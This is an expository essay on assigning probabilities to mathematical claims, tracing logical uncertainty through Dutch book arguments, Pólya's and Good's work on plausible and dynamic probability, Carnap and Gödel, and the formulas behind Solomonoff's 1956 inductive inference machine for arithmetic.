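# Bayesian credences over mathematical truths, from Solomonoff's early work to logical uncertainty in AI agents

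## What it means to give a probability to a mathematical claim

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known, such as whether a conjecture follows from the axioms of arithmetic or what number a given program will print. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, starts with the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is one particular number, nothing random goes into it, and nobody has the computing power to work it out in reasonable time. Mathematicians make finer guesses of the same kind. Someone who hasn't yet tried any divisors of a huge number N can reasonably use the prime number theorem to give it a probability of 1/ln N of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for N near 10^100.

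People give mathematical claims numbers that look like probabilities, and act on them when deciding which conjecture deserves a year's work. But the usual rules of probability require a reasoner to give probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every claim that contradicts one, before doing any mathematics. The mathematicians George Pólya and I. J. Good took up probabilities for mathematical claims in the 1940s and 1950s, and work on them has continued up to the AI systems of 2026. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, is often credited with the idea, but his 1964 theory is about predicting sequences and assumes a reasoner who already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

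### Credences, bets and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and is usually interpreted as a price. Someone with credence 0.3 in rain tomorrow considers 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and will buy or sell at that price.

Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. Three of these laws matter here: no credence is below 0, every logical truth has credence 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. The credences in a claim and in its negation therefore add up to 1.

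The best-known argument for obeying the laws of probability, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that a reasoner who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the reasoner's own prices but together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a reasoner with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. This reasoner pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the reasoner spends $105, gets back $100, and loses $5 either way. The bookie can arrange these bets knowing only the reasoner's prices and nothing about the claim itself.

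The conditional probability of A given B, written Pr(A | B), is Pr(A and B) divided by Pr(B). Two tosses of a fair coin both land heads with probability 1/4, but given that the first landed heads the figure is 1/2. Bayes' theorem turns such probabilities around:

Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) / Pr(E)

On learning the evidence E, a Bayesian reasoner moves its credence in the hypothesis H to Pr(H | E).

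The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's essay, applied the theorem to an example from school geometry. Someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, in terms of the height and the radii of the two ends, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this check, so Pr(E | H) is 1. Corfield supposes a 0.1 probability that the formula is wrong and passes anyway, which makes Pr(E) equal to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The credence in the formula should therefore rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.

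That is surely a sensible way to react, but strictly it breaks the rules of probability. Whether the formula is right depends only on the axioms of geometry, so a coherent reasoner who accepts those axioms would have held credence 1 or 0 in it before the friend spoke, and would have had nothing to learn.

### Proof, arithmetic and computation

A formal proof is a finite list of sentences in a fixed symbolic language. Each sentence is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of a few fixed rules. A computer can check the proof mechanically, one sentence at a time.

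Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers. It writes each number as 0 or a successor, so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of the axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). From these it follows that 1 + 1 = 2, since S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0. Other axioms cover multiplication and induction (if a property holds of 0, and holds of the successor of every number that has it, then it holds of all numbers). This is enough to state Fermat's last theorem or Goldbach's conjecture. It is also enough to state what a program will print, because one can code the program and every step of its run as numbers.

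A question is computable if some program answers every instance of it and always finishes. Whether a number is prime is computable, because a program can try every smaller divisor. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that whether an arbitrary program ever stops is not computable. Whether an arbitrary sentence is a theorem of Peano arithmetic is not computable either. A program can print the theorems one after another forever, but a sentence that has not appeared yet may appear later or never.

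The digits of π are among the easy cases. A program can compute the 87,653rd digit quickly, and Peano arithmetic can prove what the program prints by retracing its run step by step. So Peano arithmetic can either prove or disprove the claim "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", stated as a claim about such a program, but a person who has not run the program does not know which.

### Two ways of not knowing an output

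*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer program to distinguish two kinds of ignorance. An onlooker who knows the whole program may not know its output because the input came from a coin toss they did not see. The onlooker may also not know the output when there is no hidden input, because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and they have not worked it out.

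The onlooker has empirical uncertainty about the hidden coin, since someone has to look to learn how it landed. Not knowing the digit is logical uncertainty, which thinking can reduce without any new observation of the world. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a technical paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the goal in similar terms, as a theory of reasoning for someone who knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output.

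Most real problems mix the two. To test a hypothesis against evidence with Bayes' theorem, a reasoner needs Pr(E | H), and LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* points out that this requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. By 1915, astronomers had known for at least fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory did not explain. When Einstein derived the shift from general relativity that year, his confidence in the theory rightly rose, although he had made no new observation. He had learned a logical fact by doing the calculation, that his theory entails the old data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology presents the case as a difficulty for the rule that credences change only on new evidence.

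The twin prime conjecture, a claim of pure mathematics, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs differ by no more than some fixed, much larger number. Garrabrant and colleagues recall that the proof tempted them to raise their credence in the conjecture, though they had observed nothing new about the physical world.

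### Why coherence requires certainty about every theorem

The conflict with probability theory takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose A implies B. There are two separate ways for B to be true, with A or without it, so

Pr(B) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(B and not A)

If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). This follows from Pr(B) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(not-A and B). The first term equals Pr(A), because B is true whenever A is, and the second term cannot be negative. The inequality is uncontroversial when A is "the horse won" and B is "the horse finished".

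Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a theorem. A theorem follows from any premise, because its proof need not use the premise, so this one follows from 1 + 1 = 2. By the inequality, a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which means completely sure. Garrabrant and colleagues give this example and note that Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

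Here, "implies" means that one statement can be proved from another. If it is raining in Lisbon, the sentence "if 1 + 1 = 2, then it is raining in Lisbon" is true, but the rain can't be proved from arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner may doubt it. The claim about the digit can be proved from arithmetic, whether or not anyone has written the proof down.

False claims cause the same problem. If the digit is not a 7, then "it is a 7" contradicts the axioms, and a contradiction implies everything. By the same inequality, a credence of 0.5 in a contradiction requires a credence of at least 0.5 in everything it implies. LessWrong's article shows the absurd result for the googolth digit, taking odd and even as equally likely. One of the two claims is false, so it implies, among other things, that the bettor will win $1 billion. A 0.5 chance of $1 billion is worth $500 million, so the bettor should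 be willing to pay that much for the bet.

Yuan reaches the general result from a slightly different set of laws, one of which gives equivalent sentences equal probability. If the axioms of Peano arithmetic are certain, every provable sentence is equivalent to a trivial truth and so has probability 1. The reasoner can be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Laws that seem to concern only how credences fit together therefore bring in logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

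This violation is also hard to see from the numbers alone. A person who assigns 0.1 to each of the ten possible digits has credences that add up to 1, as they should, unlike the 0.75 and 0.30 in the earlier example, so one has to compute the digit to find the fault.

### A bookie who has done the calculation

Suppose again that the digit is a 7, and that the reasoner prices the claim at 0.10. A bookie who has run the program buys from the reasoner, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. The ticket is certain to pay, so the reasoner is certain to lose 90 cents to the bookie. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, anyone who prices a logical truth at Q stands to lose 1 − Q on such a bet, so the only safe price is 1.

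Strictly by the definition, this is a Dutch book and the reasoner is irrational. But the bookie won by knowing something the reasoner did not, rather than by finding an inconsistency among the reasoner's prices. A bookie who had peeked at a hidden coin could take money just as reliably from someone who reasonably priced heads at 0.50.

Defenders of the test can answer that the coin might have landed the other way, whereas the digit could not have been different. That is true, but whether the reasoner faces a "sure loss" depends on what "sure" means. If a sure loss is one that does not depend on how the world happens to be, the reasoner faces one on the digit but not on the coin. If it is one the reasoner could foresee given what is known at the time, neither loss is sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books considers a third reading, on which "sure" means that a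 mechanical procedure could decide the matter. This reading does not justify certainty about every logical truth either, because no procedure can decide, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth.

The digit claim is a theorem or a contradiction, so the only price that avoids a Dutch book is 1 or 0, whichever is correct, and the reasoner does not know which. Suppose the reasoner guesses 0 for "this digit is a 7" at each of a thousand places in π. A bookie who has computed nothing can then take a thousand $1 tickets for free. In the long stretches of π that people have computed, each digit turns up about a tenth of the time, so around 100 tickets will pay and the reasoner will lose about $100. At 10 cents a ticket, the reasoner would have taken in $100 and roughly broken even. The same encyclopedia entry says that someone who knows a claim is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood,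 but has no idea which, may reasonably hold credence 0.5 in it, and that this reflects the evidence better than an extreme credence would.

Many Bayesians reply that coherence is an ideal. They rely on a distinction, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, between how credences ought to be if all were well and what a particular person ought to do now. It may be that credences ought to be coherent even though nobody ought to drop everything to make them so. This reply keeps the laws as a description of the ideal but doesn't help anyone choose a number. Someone who puts 0.10 on a 7 and someone who puts 0.95 on it for no reason both fall short of the ideal, but the second is plainly doing worse. Telling them apart requires a weaker test. Good proposed a weakened form of coherence for limited reasoners in 1950, and the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed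 another in 1967. The test in *Logical Induction* limits how much computing the bookie may do.

### Tautologies and theorems

One way to shrink the problem is to require certainty about fewer sentences. The weakest of several versions of the second law of probability requires credence 1 only for tautologies, which are sentences that are true on every row of a truth table, such as "the ball is white or it is not white". A stronger version requires it for all logical truths, including "if b has property F, then something has property F". That sentence's truth cannot be established by a truth table, which represents its two halves as unrelated sentences.

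A forum post titled *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* argues that a Bayesian needs only the weaker, Boolean kind, which covers the logic of *and*, *or* and *not*. A poker player must be certain that the next card is a heart or not a heart, but can calculate odds without any opinion about Fermat's last theorem. That seems right for poker, but one reply brought up Solomonoff's method of prediction, which gives weight to every program that prints the data seen so far. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and prints those data only if it finds one. To know whether this program deserves any weight, the reasoner has to know whether the theorem is true. The poster largely conceded the point, but had some doubt about whether such knowledge amounts to assigning the theorem a probability.

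The weak version has a drawback even where it does apply. Truth tables treat "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is a 3" as unrelated sentences. A reasoner bound only by tautologies may therefore assign 0.10 to the first, which is desirable, but it may also assign 0.9 to both, even though arithmetic rules out both being true.

Becoming certain that a sentence is a tautology can also take a lot of computation. A truth table for n basic sentences has 2^n rows. Ten sentences give 1,024 rows, but a hundred give about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take a machine checking a billion rows a second about 40 trillion years. Some programs can check many large formulas far faster. But nobody has found a method that is fast on all formulas, and finding one would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

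Tautologies can also express a great deal of arithmetic. Multiplying numbers up to a fixed size can be reduced to applying *and*, *or* and *not* to binary digits, so for any particular prime one can write a long tautology expressing the fact that no two smaller numbers multiply to give it. Any program run for a fixed number of steps can be encoded in the same way, with one basic sentence for each bit of memory at each step. The claim "if the machine starts like this and follows its rules, it prints a 7" then becomes a very long formula. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the formula for the program that computes it is a tautology, so a reasoner certain of every tautology would be certain of that formula.

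## Pólya and Good on the probability of theorems, 1941 to 1977

The mathematician George Pólya wanted to know how his colleagues decide what to believe before they can prove it. He wrote about the question in a 1941 paper, "Heuristic Reasoning and the Theory of Probability", and a two-volume 1954 book, *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning*. *Euler and Heuristic Reasoning* gives Pólya's definition of heuristic reasoning as reasoning that is "provisional and plausible only" and aims to find the solution to a problem.

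Pólya's account centres on what he called the fundamental inductive pattern. If A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. It would be a fallacy to deduce that A is true, since B may be true for other reasons, but Pólya thought that no reasonable person doubted the weaker inference.

### Euler's conjecture about 8n + 3

One of Pólya's cases is Leonhard Euler's 1775 conjecture that every number of the form 8n + 3, with n at least 1, is a square plus twice a prime. It holds for the first few numbers: 11 = 1 + 2×5, 19 = 9 + 2×5, 27 = 1 + 2×13. Mazur (2012) goes through the case in detail in *Is it plausible?*, and the conjecture was still open when he wrote.

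Euler cared about it because it implies something he already believed, that every whole number is the sum of three triangular numbers. (The triangular numbers are 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, the numbers of dots in ever larger triangles.) The derivation is short:

- Suppose 8n + 3 = a² + 2p, with p prime. Then a is odd, and an odd square leaves remainder 1 on division by 8. So 2p leaves remainder 2, and p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.
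- By a theorem of Fermat's, every such prime is a sum of two squares, p = u² + v². Then 2p = (u + v)² + (u − v)², and both of these squares are odd.
- So 8n + 3 is a sum of three odd squares. Any odd square (2x + 1)² equals 8 times the triangular number x(x + 1)/2, plus 1. Subtracting 3 from both sides and dividing by 8 leaves n as a sum of three triangular numbers.

For n = 4, the number is 35 = 9 + 2×13. Since 13 = 3² + 2², doubling it gives 26 = 5² + 1², so 35 = 3² + 5² + 1². The corresponding triangular numbers are 1, 3 and 0, which add up to 4.

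Nobody published a proof of the claim about triangular numbers in Euler's lifetime; Gauss proved it in 1796. Euler had proved that his new conjecture implied this old belief, but he had not verified the belief itself. The implication still made the conjecture more plausible, because the old belief was already plausible. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known the implication from the start, so it could have gained nothing by finding it.

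### The pattern in numbers

Write q for the probability that B would be true even if A were false. Since A implies B, Bayes' theorem becomes

Pr(A | B) = Pr(A) / (Pr(A) + q × (1 − Pr(A)))

With a prior of 0.5 and q = 0.2, this is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, the same sum as in Corfield's example of the cone. Other values of q give very different results from the same prior:

| Probability of B if A is false | Credence in A after B is verified |
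| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |

The denominator in the formula is Pr(B), so verifying B divides the reasoner's credence in A by their prior credence in B. A consequence therefore supports a conjecture more strongly the less it was expected, which is Pólya's other main claim.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes, illustrates the difference. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, reports that computers have verified it up to 4 × 10^18. The philosopher Alan Baker argued that this should raise confidence only a little, because almost all numbers are far bigger than any checked so far. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, quotes Gottlob Frege's more general worry that numbers have "none of that uniformity"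 that makes induction reliable elsewhere.

Gowers is much more impressed by tables showing in how many ways each even number is a sum of two primes. If the primes behave like a random selection of numbers, apart from obvious constraints such as not being multiples of 3, one can estimate these counts. Even multiples of 3, for example, should have about twice as many ways as other even numbers. The tables match these predictions closely. In Pólya's terms, q is close to 1 for one more successful check and very small for a table of correct counts. Strictly, though, the counts confirm the random model, and Goldbach's conjecture only through it.

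### When the direction is wrong

The first row of the table is a small exception to Pólya's pattern. If B would be true whether or not A is, verifying B does not make A more probable. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau illustrate this in *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?*, on Bayesian Spectacles, with a train that runs every 15 minutes on Mondays. If it runs every 15 minutes all week, seeing it do so today is no evidence that today is Monday. They ask whether this ever happens in mathematics, and find no case among the few conjectures they tried.

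This happened with Gauss's conjecture that only finitely many number systems of a certain kind share any given "class number", a measure of how far factorisation into primes fails to be unique. Erich Hecke derived the conjecture from a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn, building on work by Max Deuring, derived it from the assumption that the generalised hypothesis is false. Gauss's conjecture is therefore true whether or not the hypothesis is, so its truth is no evidence for the hypothesis. Before 1934, a mathematician who knew only Hecke's result could reasonably have counted it as support, because the value of q depends on what people have worked out so far.

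A more serious failure occurs when the reasoner learns B along with something else. Corfield (2001) gives an example in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, while discussing the computer scientist Judea Pearl's criticism of Pólya. Any number divisible by 4 is even. Suppose a number is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. Learning that it is even raises the probability that it is divisible by 4 from 1/4 to 1/2. But if the reasoner learns that it is either 2 or 6, which also implies that it is even, the probability falls to 0.

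Something similar can happen with real theorems. Mazur notes that proving a special case of a conjecture can fail to support the conjecture, or even count against it, if the proof visibly breaks down in the general case. Here too the mathematician has learned more than B, because she has also learned how the proof of B works and where it fails. So Pólya's claim about direction is correct only for someone who was not already certain of B and who learns B and nothing else relevant.

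### Why Pólya left out the numbers

Pólya held that everyone should agree on the direction of such a change, but that its size may differ between people. One of his reasons was a calculation about the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers had used Newton's theory to work out where an unseen planet must be to account for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and found it within about a degree of that position. Pólya estimated the probability of this as 1/180, the chance that a random point on the circle along which the planets appear to move would fall so close. The discovery would then multiply the credence in Newton's theory by 180, so that credence must have been below 1/180 beforehand or it would now exceed 1. No astronomer of the time doubted Newton that much, and Pólya concluded that it was safer to do without numbers.

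Corfield recounts that the physicist Edwin Jaynes found the mistake. Someone who already trusts Newton's theory also expects the planet to be where the theory puts it, so the prior probability of the discovery is much higher than 1/180. Suppose their credence in the theory is 0.9, and the chance of finding the planet there if the theory is wrong is 1/180. The prior probability of the discovery is then 0.9 + 0.1/180, and the discovery raises their credence in the theory to about 0.9994. Jaynes says that Pólya accepted the correction.

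Pólya's other reasons still hold. Two mathematicians with the same training may react differently to the same evidence because they have worked on different problems. In Euler's case, q is the probability that every number is a sum of three triangular numbers if the conjecture about 8n + 3 is false. Someone who is nearly convinced of the claim about triangular numbers on other grounds might set q at 0.9, and someone who finds the claim surprising might set it at 0.5. If both initially give the conjecture a probability of 0.5, a proof of the claim raises that probability to 0.53 for the first person and 0.67 for the second. Bayes' theorem determines the size of the change for a given q, but mathematicians have no agreed way of choosing q.

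Many decisions don't need exact probabilities. The French Academy of Sciences refused to examine the many papers from strangers who claimed to have squared the circle, years before anyone had proved the task impossible. Corfield reconstructs the Academy's reasoning by multiplying the probability that the task is possible by the probability that an unknown author would have a correct proof if it were. If each is around one in a thousand, the product is around one in a million, and it hardly matters if either estimate is off by a factor of ten.

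The disagreement over numbers extended to whether a machine could draw plausible inferences. Pólya wrote in 1954, "I think you can never build a machine that will draw plausible inferences". His reason was that machines lack the background a person has. Jaynes, who credited Pólya with many of his ideas, built his theory around an imaginary robot that draws such inferences.

### Carnap's requirement and Gödel's example

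The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, one of Solomonoff's teachers, wanted probabilities that did not depend on the person. His *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) treats the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence as a logical relation between the two. Garrabrant and colleagues trace to Carnap the requirement that a reasoner avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 for claims that nobody has proved or disproved. This requirement is more useful for mathematics than Carnap's own theory, in which anything that follows logically from the evidence has probability 1.

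Kurt Gödel thought some mathematical probabilities could already be estimated. In his 1951 lecture, he gave an example, which MacFie quotes, that for every n there is a nonzero digit between the nth and the n²th digits of π. Gödel said the probability of this claim converges to 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos later asked how anyone would calculate such a probability, and for which n it would pass 0.999.

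If the digits of π behave like random ones, the question has an answer. There are n² − n − 1 digits strictly between the nth and the n²th, so the chance that they are all 0 is 1 in 10^(n² − n − 1). That is 1 in 10 for n = 2, 1 in 100,000 for n = 3, and negligible for larger n. Checking the single case n = 2 therefore raises the probability above 0.999. But almost all of this confidence comes from the assumption of randomness rather than the checking. Gowers notes that nobody has even ruled out that the digits of π are all 0s and 1s from some point on.

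Without that assumption, a reasoner's credence in a general claim G need not approach 1 as more checks succeed. Suppose the credence starts at 0.5. It approaches 1 only if the reasoner's prior credence that the first N checks all succeed falls towards 0.5 as N grows. If that prior credence levels off at 0.8, the credence in G never rises above 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. The laws of probability for finite sets of claims allow this.

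### Good's weaker rule

I. J. Good worked as a statistician under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, where the two measured evidence by how much it multiplied the odds on a hypothesis. They expressed this factor in decibans by taking ten times its base-10 logarithm. Verifying a consequence with q = 0.2 multiplies the odds by 5, which is about 7 decibans.

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), Good recognised that only a logically omniscient reasoner can have probabilities that satisfy both coherence and Bayes' theorem, as Garrabrant and colleagues report. Pólya's examples had left this implicit. The standard rule requires logically equivalent claims to have equal probability. For reasoners who are not logically omniscient, Good proposed a weaker condition that requires this only once the reasoner has seen that the claims are equivalent.

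Corfield gives the example of someone who assigns "91 is prime" a credence of 0.6. Under the standard rule this person is incoherent, because 91 = 7 × 13. Good's rule allows the 0.6 until the person notices the factors, and then the credence must drop to 0.

Good's rule is less clear about what counts as noticing a contradiction. Corfield asks whether someone who knows that 7 × 13 = 91 should also be expected to know that this contradicts the claim that 91 is prime. If so, the rule requires at least some deduction from what the reasoner already knows, and it needs a limit on how much. If not, a person could multiply 7 by 13 and go on betting that 91 is prime without breaking the rule. The rule is a clear improvement for Fermat's last theorem, which took centuries to prove, but it is much vaguer about deductions that take only a couple of seconds.

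Good also answered Pólya's doubts about numbers, arguing that people can usually judge a probability only to within an interval. Suppose a mathematician puts the prior for a conjecture between 0.4 and 0.6, and q, the probability that the consequence would hold if the conjecture were false, between 0.1 and 0.4. After the consequence is verified, the credence is between 0.63 and 0.94. This range is wide, but all of it is above the original one, so the mathematician knows that the conjecture has become more probable, and roughly by how much.

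### Probabilities that change by calculation alone

In a 1968 paper, Good named a probability that changes through thinking, without any new observation, "evolving probability". By 1977, in "Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge", he was calling it dynamic probability.

Chess was Good's main example. In a 1998 speech quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki, he recalled discussing chess-playing machines with Turing in 1941. The rules of chess determine whether any position, with perfect play on both sides, is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and both players can see the whole board. Yet a strong player may give White a 60% chance of winning, study the position for ten minutes, and raise the estimate to 95%, even though the position hasn't changed.

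Suppose White has two moves, and at a glance the first seems to give a 0.6 chance of winning and the second 0.5. White prefers the first, so the position seems to be worth 0.6. White then looks one move deeper and sees that Black has two replies to the first move, one leaving White with a 0.7 chance and the other with 0.3. Black will choose the second reply, so the first move is worth only 0.3. If the second move still looks like 0.5 after a similar check, White should switch to it, and the position is now worth 0.5. Chess programs use this procedure, called minimax, to a much greater depth. They can't follow every line to checkmate, so they stop at some point and put rough estimates at the ends of the branches.

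A passage on the Chess Programming Wiki extends this to theorems. One can treat Goldbach's conjecture as a game in which an opponent names an even number and the prover must reply with two primes that add up to it. The conjecture is true if the prover can always reply. The passage calls the minimax value of such a game, calculated from rough probabilities at the ends of the branches, the "superficial probability" of the theorem. A known weakness of this method is that the highest of several rough estimates often happens to be too high.

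### The objection from Bayesian updating

A strict Bayesian changes a credence in a hypothesis H only by conditioning on something learned. A chess player whose credence rises from 60% to 95% after ten minutes of thought has made no observation, so on this view the change violates the rules. Treating the result of the calculation as evidence doesn't solve the problem, because a coherent reasoner already gives a correct result E probability 1, so Pr(H | E) = Pr(H).

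The formal point is right, and Good accepted it by giving up the standard axiom about equivalent claims. He defended dynamic probability on the grounds that people cannot do without it. A chess player has to move before the clock runs out, and a mathematician has to choose a problem without knowing which conjectures are true. Both have to decide using the probabilities they have at the time, after whatever thinking they have managed to do. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort that thinking takes. By this standard, it may be rational for a player with two minutes left to act on a rough probability of 60%, even though another hour of thought would settle the matter.

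This is a convincing reason to allow such probabilities, but it gives little guidance on what they should be. Good's rule applies once a reasoner has seen a logical connection. Before that, it does not favour 0.10 over 0.95 as the probability that an unknown digit of π has a particular value. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same complaint about later proposals that relax coherence until someone finds a proof. They say these proposals leave open how to assign probabilities when a reasoner suspects a connection but cannot yet prove it.

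## Solomonoff's 1956 machine for learning arithmetic

Good's rule didn't give a reasoner a starting probability for an unproved claim. One way to get one is to look at how similar problems turned out. In August 1956, Ray Solomonoff circulated *An Inductive Inference Machine*, which described a machine that would do this with arithmetic. The machine, which existed only on paper, would look at correctly worked problems and then fill in the missing digits of new ones.

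### From Carnap's teaching to Dartmouth

In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), his widow, Grace Solomonoff, dates the project to about 1942, when he was around 16 and wanted a general technique for solving all problems. He later recalled wondering whether one technique could solve every problem in mathematics, and whether one method could lead scientists to every scientific truth. In a 1950 letter, he wrote that he had worked out how to build a machine that would "think", and then found that it wouldn't work as well as he had expected.

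Solomonoff studied under Rudolf Carnap at the University of Chicago. In *Notes on Scientific Method*, he describes Carnap as representing each possible universe by a long string of symbols and giving every string a probability. To predict what comes next, one compares the probabilities of the strings that begin with the data so far. If the strings are three symbols long and each symbol is 0 or 1, there are eight possible universes. If each has probability 1/8, then 111 and 110 are equally probable, and someone who has seen 11 has no reason to expect a 1 rather than a 0. To learn from experience, a reasoner must therefore favour some strings over others from the start, and deciding which to favour is difficult.

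The Dartmouth College workshop, for which the mathematician John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence", ran for about eight weeks from June 18, 1956. Grace Solomonoff reconstructs it from participants' notes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. Most participants were interested in deduction. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, for example, were finishing the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in logic. Ray Solomonoff's outline for the summer began with the question "What is probability?"

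### Patterns in an array of symbols

Each problem sits somewhere in an array of 7 rows and 10 columns. Every square holds a symbol, which may be a 0, a 1, a sign for an operation or a blank space. With nine different symbols there are 9^70 possible arrays, or about 6 × 10^66, so the machine can't learn by memorising them. In the simplest problems an equals sign means "copy this row underneath", and the sign ~ means "write the opposite of each digit underneath":

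```
= 1 0 0 1        ~ 0 1 0 1
  1 0 0 1          1 0 1 0
```

Solomonoff called any arrangement of N symbols in fixed relative positions an n-gram. A prediction n-gram is an n-gram with one square marked to be predicted. One prediction n-gram amounts to the rule "wherever an equals sign has a 1 to its right, there is a 1 below that 1". A shorter one omits the equals sign, so its rule is that there is a 1 below every 1.

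The machine uses a prediction n-gram only while it is consistent, meaning that no array so far contains a counterexample. The copying rule without the equals sign works while the machine is given only copying problems, but fails at the first negation problem with a 1 in its top row.

The harder task is to find patterns worth testing. The machine builds patterns from smaller ones, using templates that Solomonoff called structures. A structure is a set of numbered squares, and the machine puts the first component of a list in the squares numbered 1, the second in those numbered 2, and so on. If the structure is two adjacent squares numbered 1 and 2, and the components are the sign ~ and a 0 with a 1 below it, the result is a negation rule for the digit next to the sign. Moving the second square one place to the right gives a rule for the digit after that. Solomonoff treated such a structure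 as "close" to the old one, and the machine would try it early if the old one had been useful.

The number of candidates grows fast with the number of squares. For a fixed shape and nine symbols, there are 729 ways to fill three squares and 59,049 ways to fill five. These counts don't include the choice of which square to predict. Solomonoff conceded that his procedure was an exhaustive search and not very efficient.

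### Utilities

To decide what to try first, the machine gives every pattern and structure a utility. For a prediction n-gram this is roughly the fraction of the blanks so far to which the pattern applied, and it is 0 if the pattern is inconsistent. A new pattern has no history, so the machine estimates its utility from the parts it came from. If structure i has utility S_i and the list of components j has utility N_j, the prior estimate is

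P_ij = A × S_i + B × N_j

The machine chooses A and B so that such estimates have small errors on the patterns it already knows. It then combines the estimate with experience:

U_ij = (C_ij + W_ij × P_ij) / (τ + W_ij)

Here τ is the number of blanks the machine has met, C_ij is the number of those blanks to which the pattern applied, and W_ij is the weight given to the prior estimate. Before the first blank, τ and C_ij are both 0, so U_ij equals the prior estimate P_ij. As τ grows, the terms containing W_ij matter less, and U_ij approaches the observed frequency C_ij/τ.

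Suppose the prior estimate is 0.2 and its weight is 10, so that it counts as much as ten blanks of experience. If the pattern applies to 6 of the first 10 blanks, its utility is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4. If it applies to 600 of the first 1,000, its utility is 602/1,010, or about 0.596.

Solomonoff set the weight at about P_ij/σ², where σ² is the average squared error of such prior estimates. This weight has a standard interpretation, although a comment added to the manuscript calls its meaning unclear. Suppose that the blanks to which a pattern applies appear at random at an unknown rate. If the prior for that rate is a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with mean P_ij and variance σ², then Bayes' theorem gives exactly Solomonoff's formula, with the weight P_ij/σ².

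The machine does use some Bayesian reasoning, but it concerns how often a pattern will be useful. A correct rule about a rarely used sign therefore has low utility, while a false rule may have high utility until its first counterexample appears.

In an appendix he sent to Simon in December 1956, Solomonoff replaced the sum in the prior estimate with a product. With a sum, a very successful structure makes any pattern built on it look promising, even if the other components are poor. The product is high only if the structure and the other components are both good.

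### Nine sixteenths

The machine puts a probability on an answer when two consistent patterns disagree. Solomonoff gives this case:

```
~ 1 0 1 1
  ? 1 0 0
```

Two patterns give different answers to this negation problem. The negation pattern puts a 0 below a 1 that follows the sign ~, while the copying pattern puts a 1 below any 1. Solomonoff supposes that the complete negation pattern has appeared 7 times in the arrays so far, and the complete copying pattern 9 times. The machine then gives the answer "1" a probability of 9/16, or about 0.56, and the answer "0" a probability of 7/16. The right answer is 0. Once the machine learns this, the copying pattern is no longer consistent, and the two never compete again.

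This conflict could not have happened under the machine's rules. If the negation pattern has a count of 7, a 0 has already appeared below a 1 seven times, and each of those cases is a counterexample to the copying pattern. The last two columns of the problem contain two more. The example therefore only illustrates the arithmetic. A real conflict could arise only between patterns that had not yet contradicted each other in any array.

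Even in a real conflict, the ratio of the counts would be a poor guide to the answer. If the trainer had shown the machine twice as many copying problems, giving the copying pattern a count of 18, the probability of "1" would rise to 18/25, or 0.72. But the sign ~ at the start of the row shows that this is a negation problem, so the number of earlier copying problems should make no difference.

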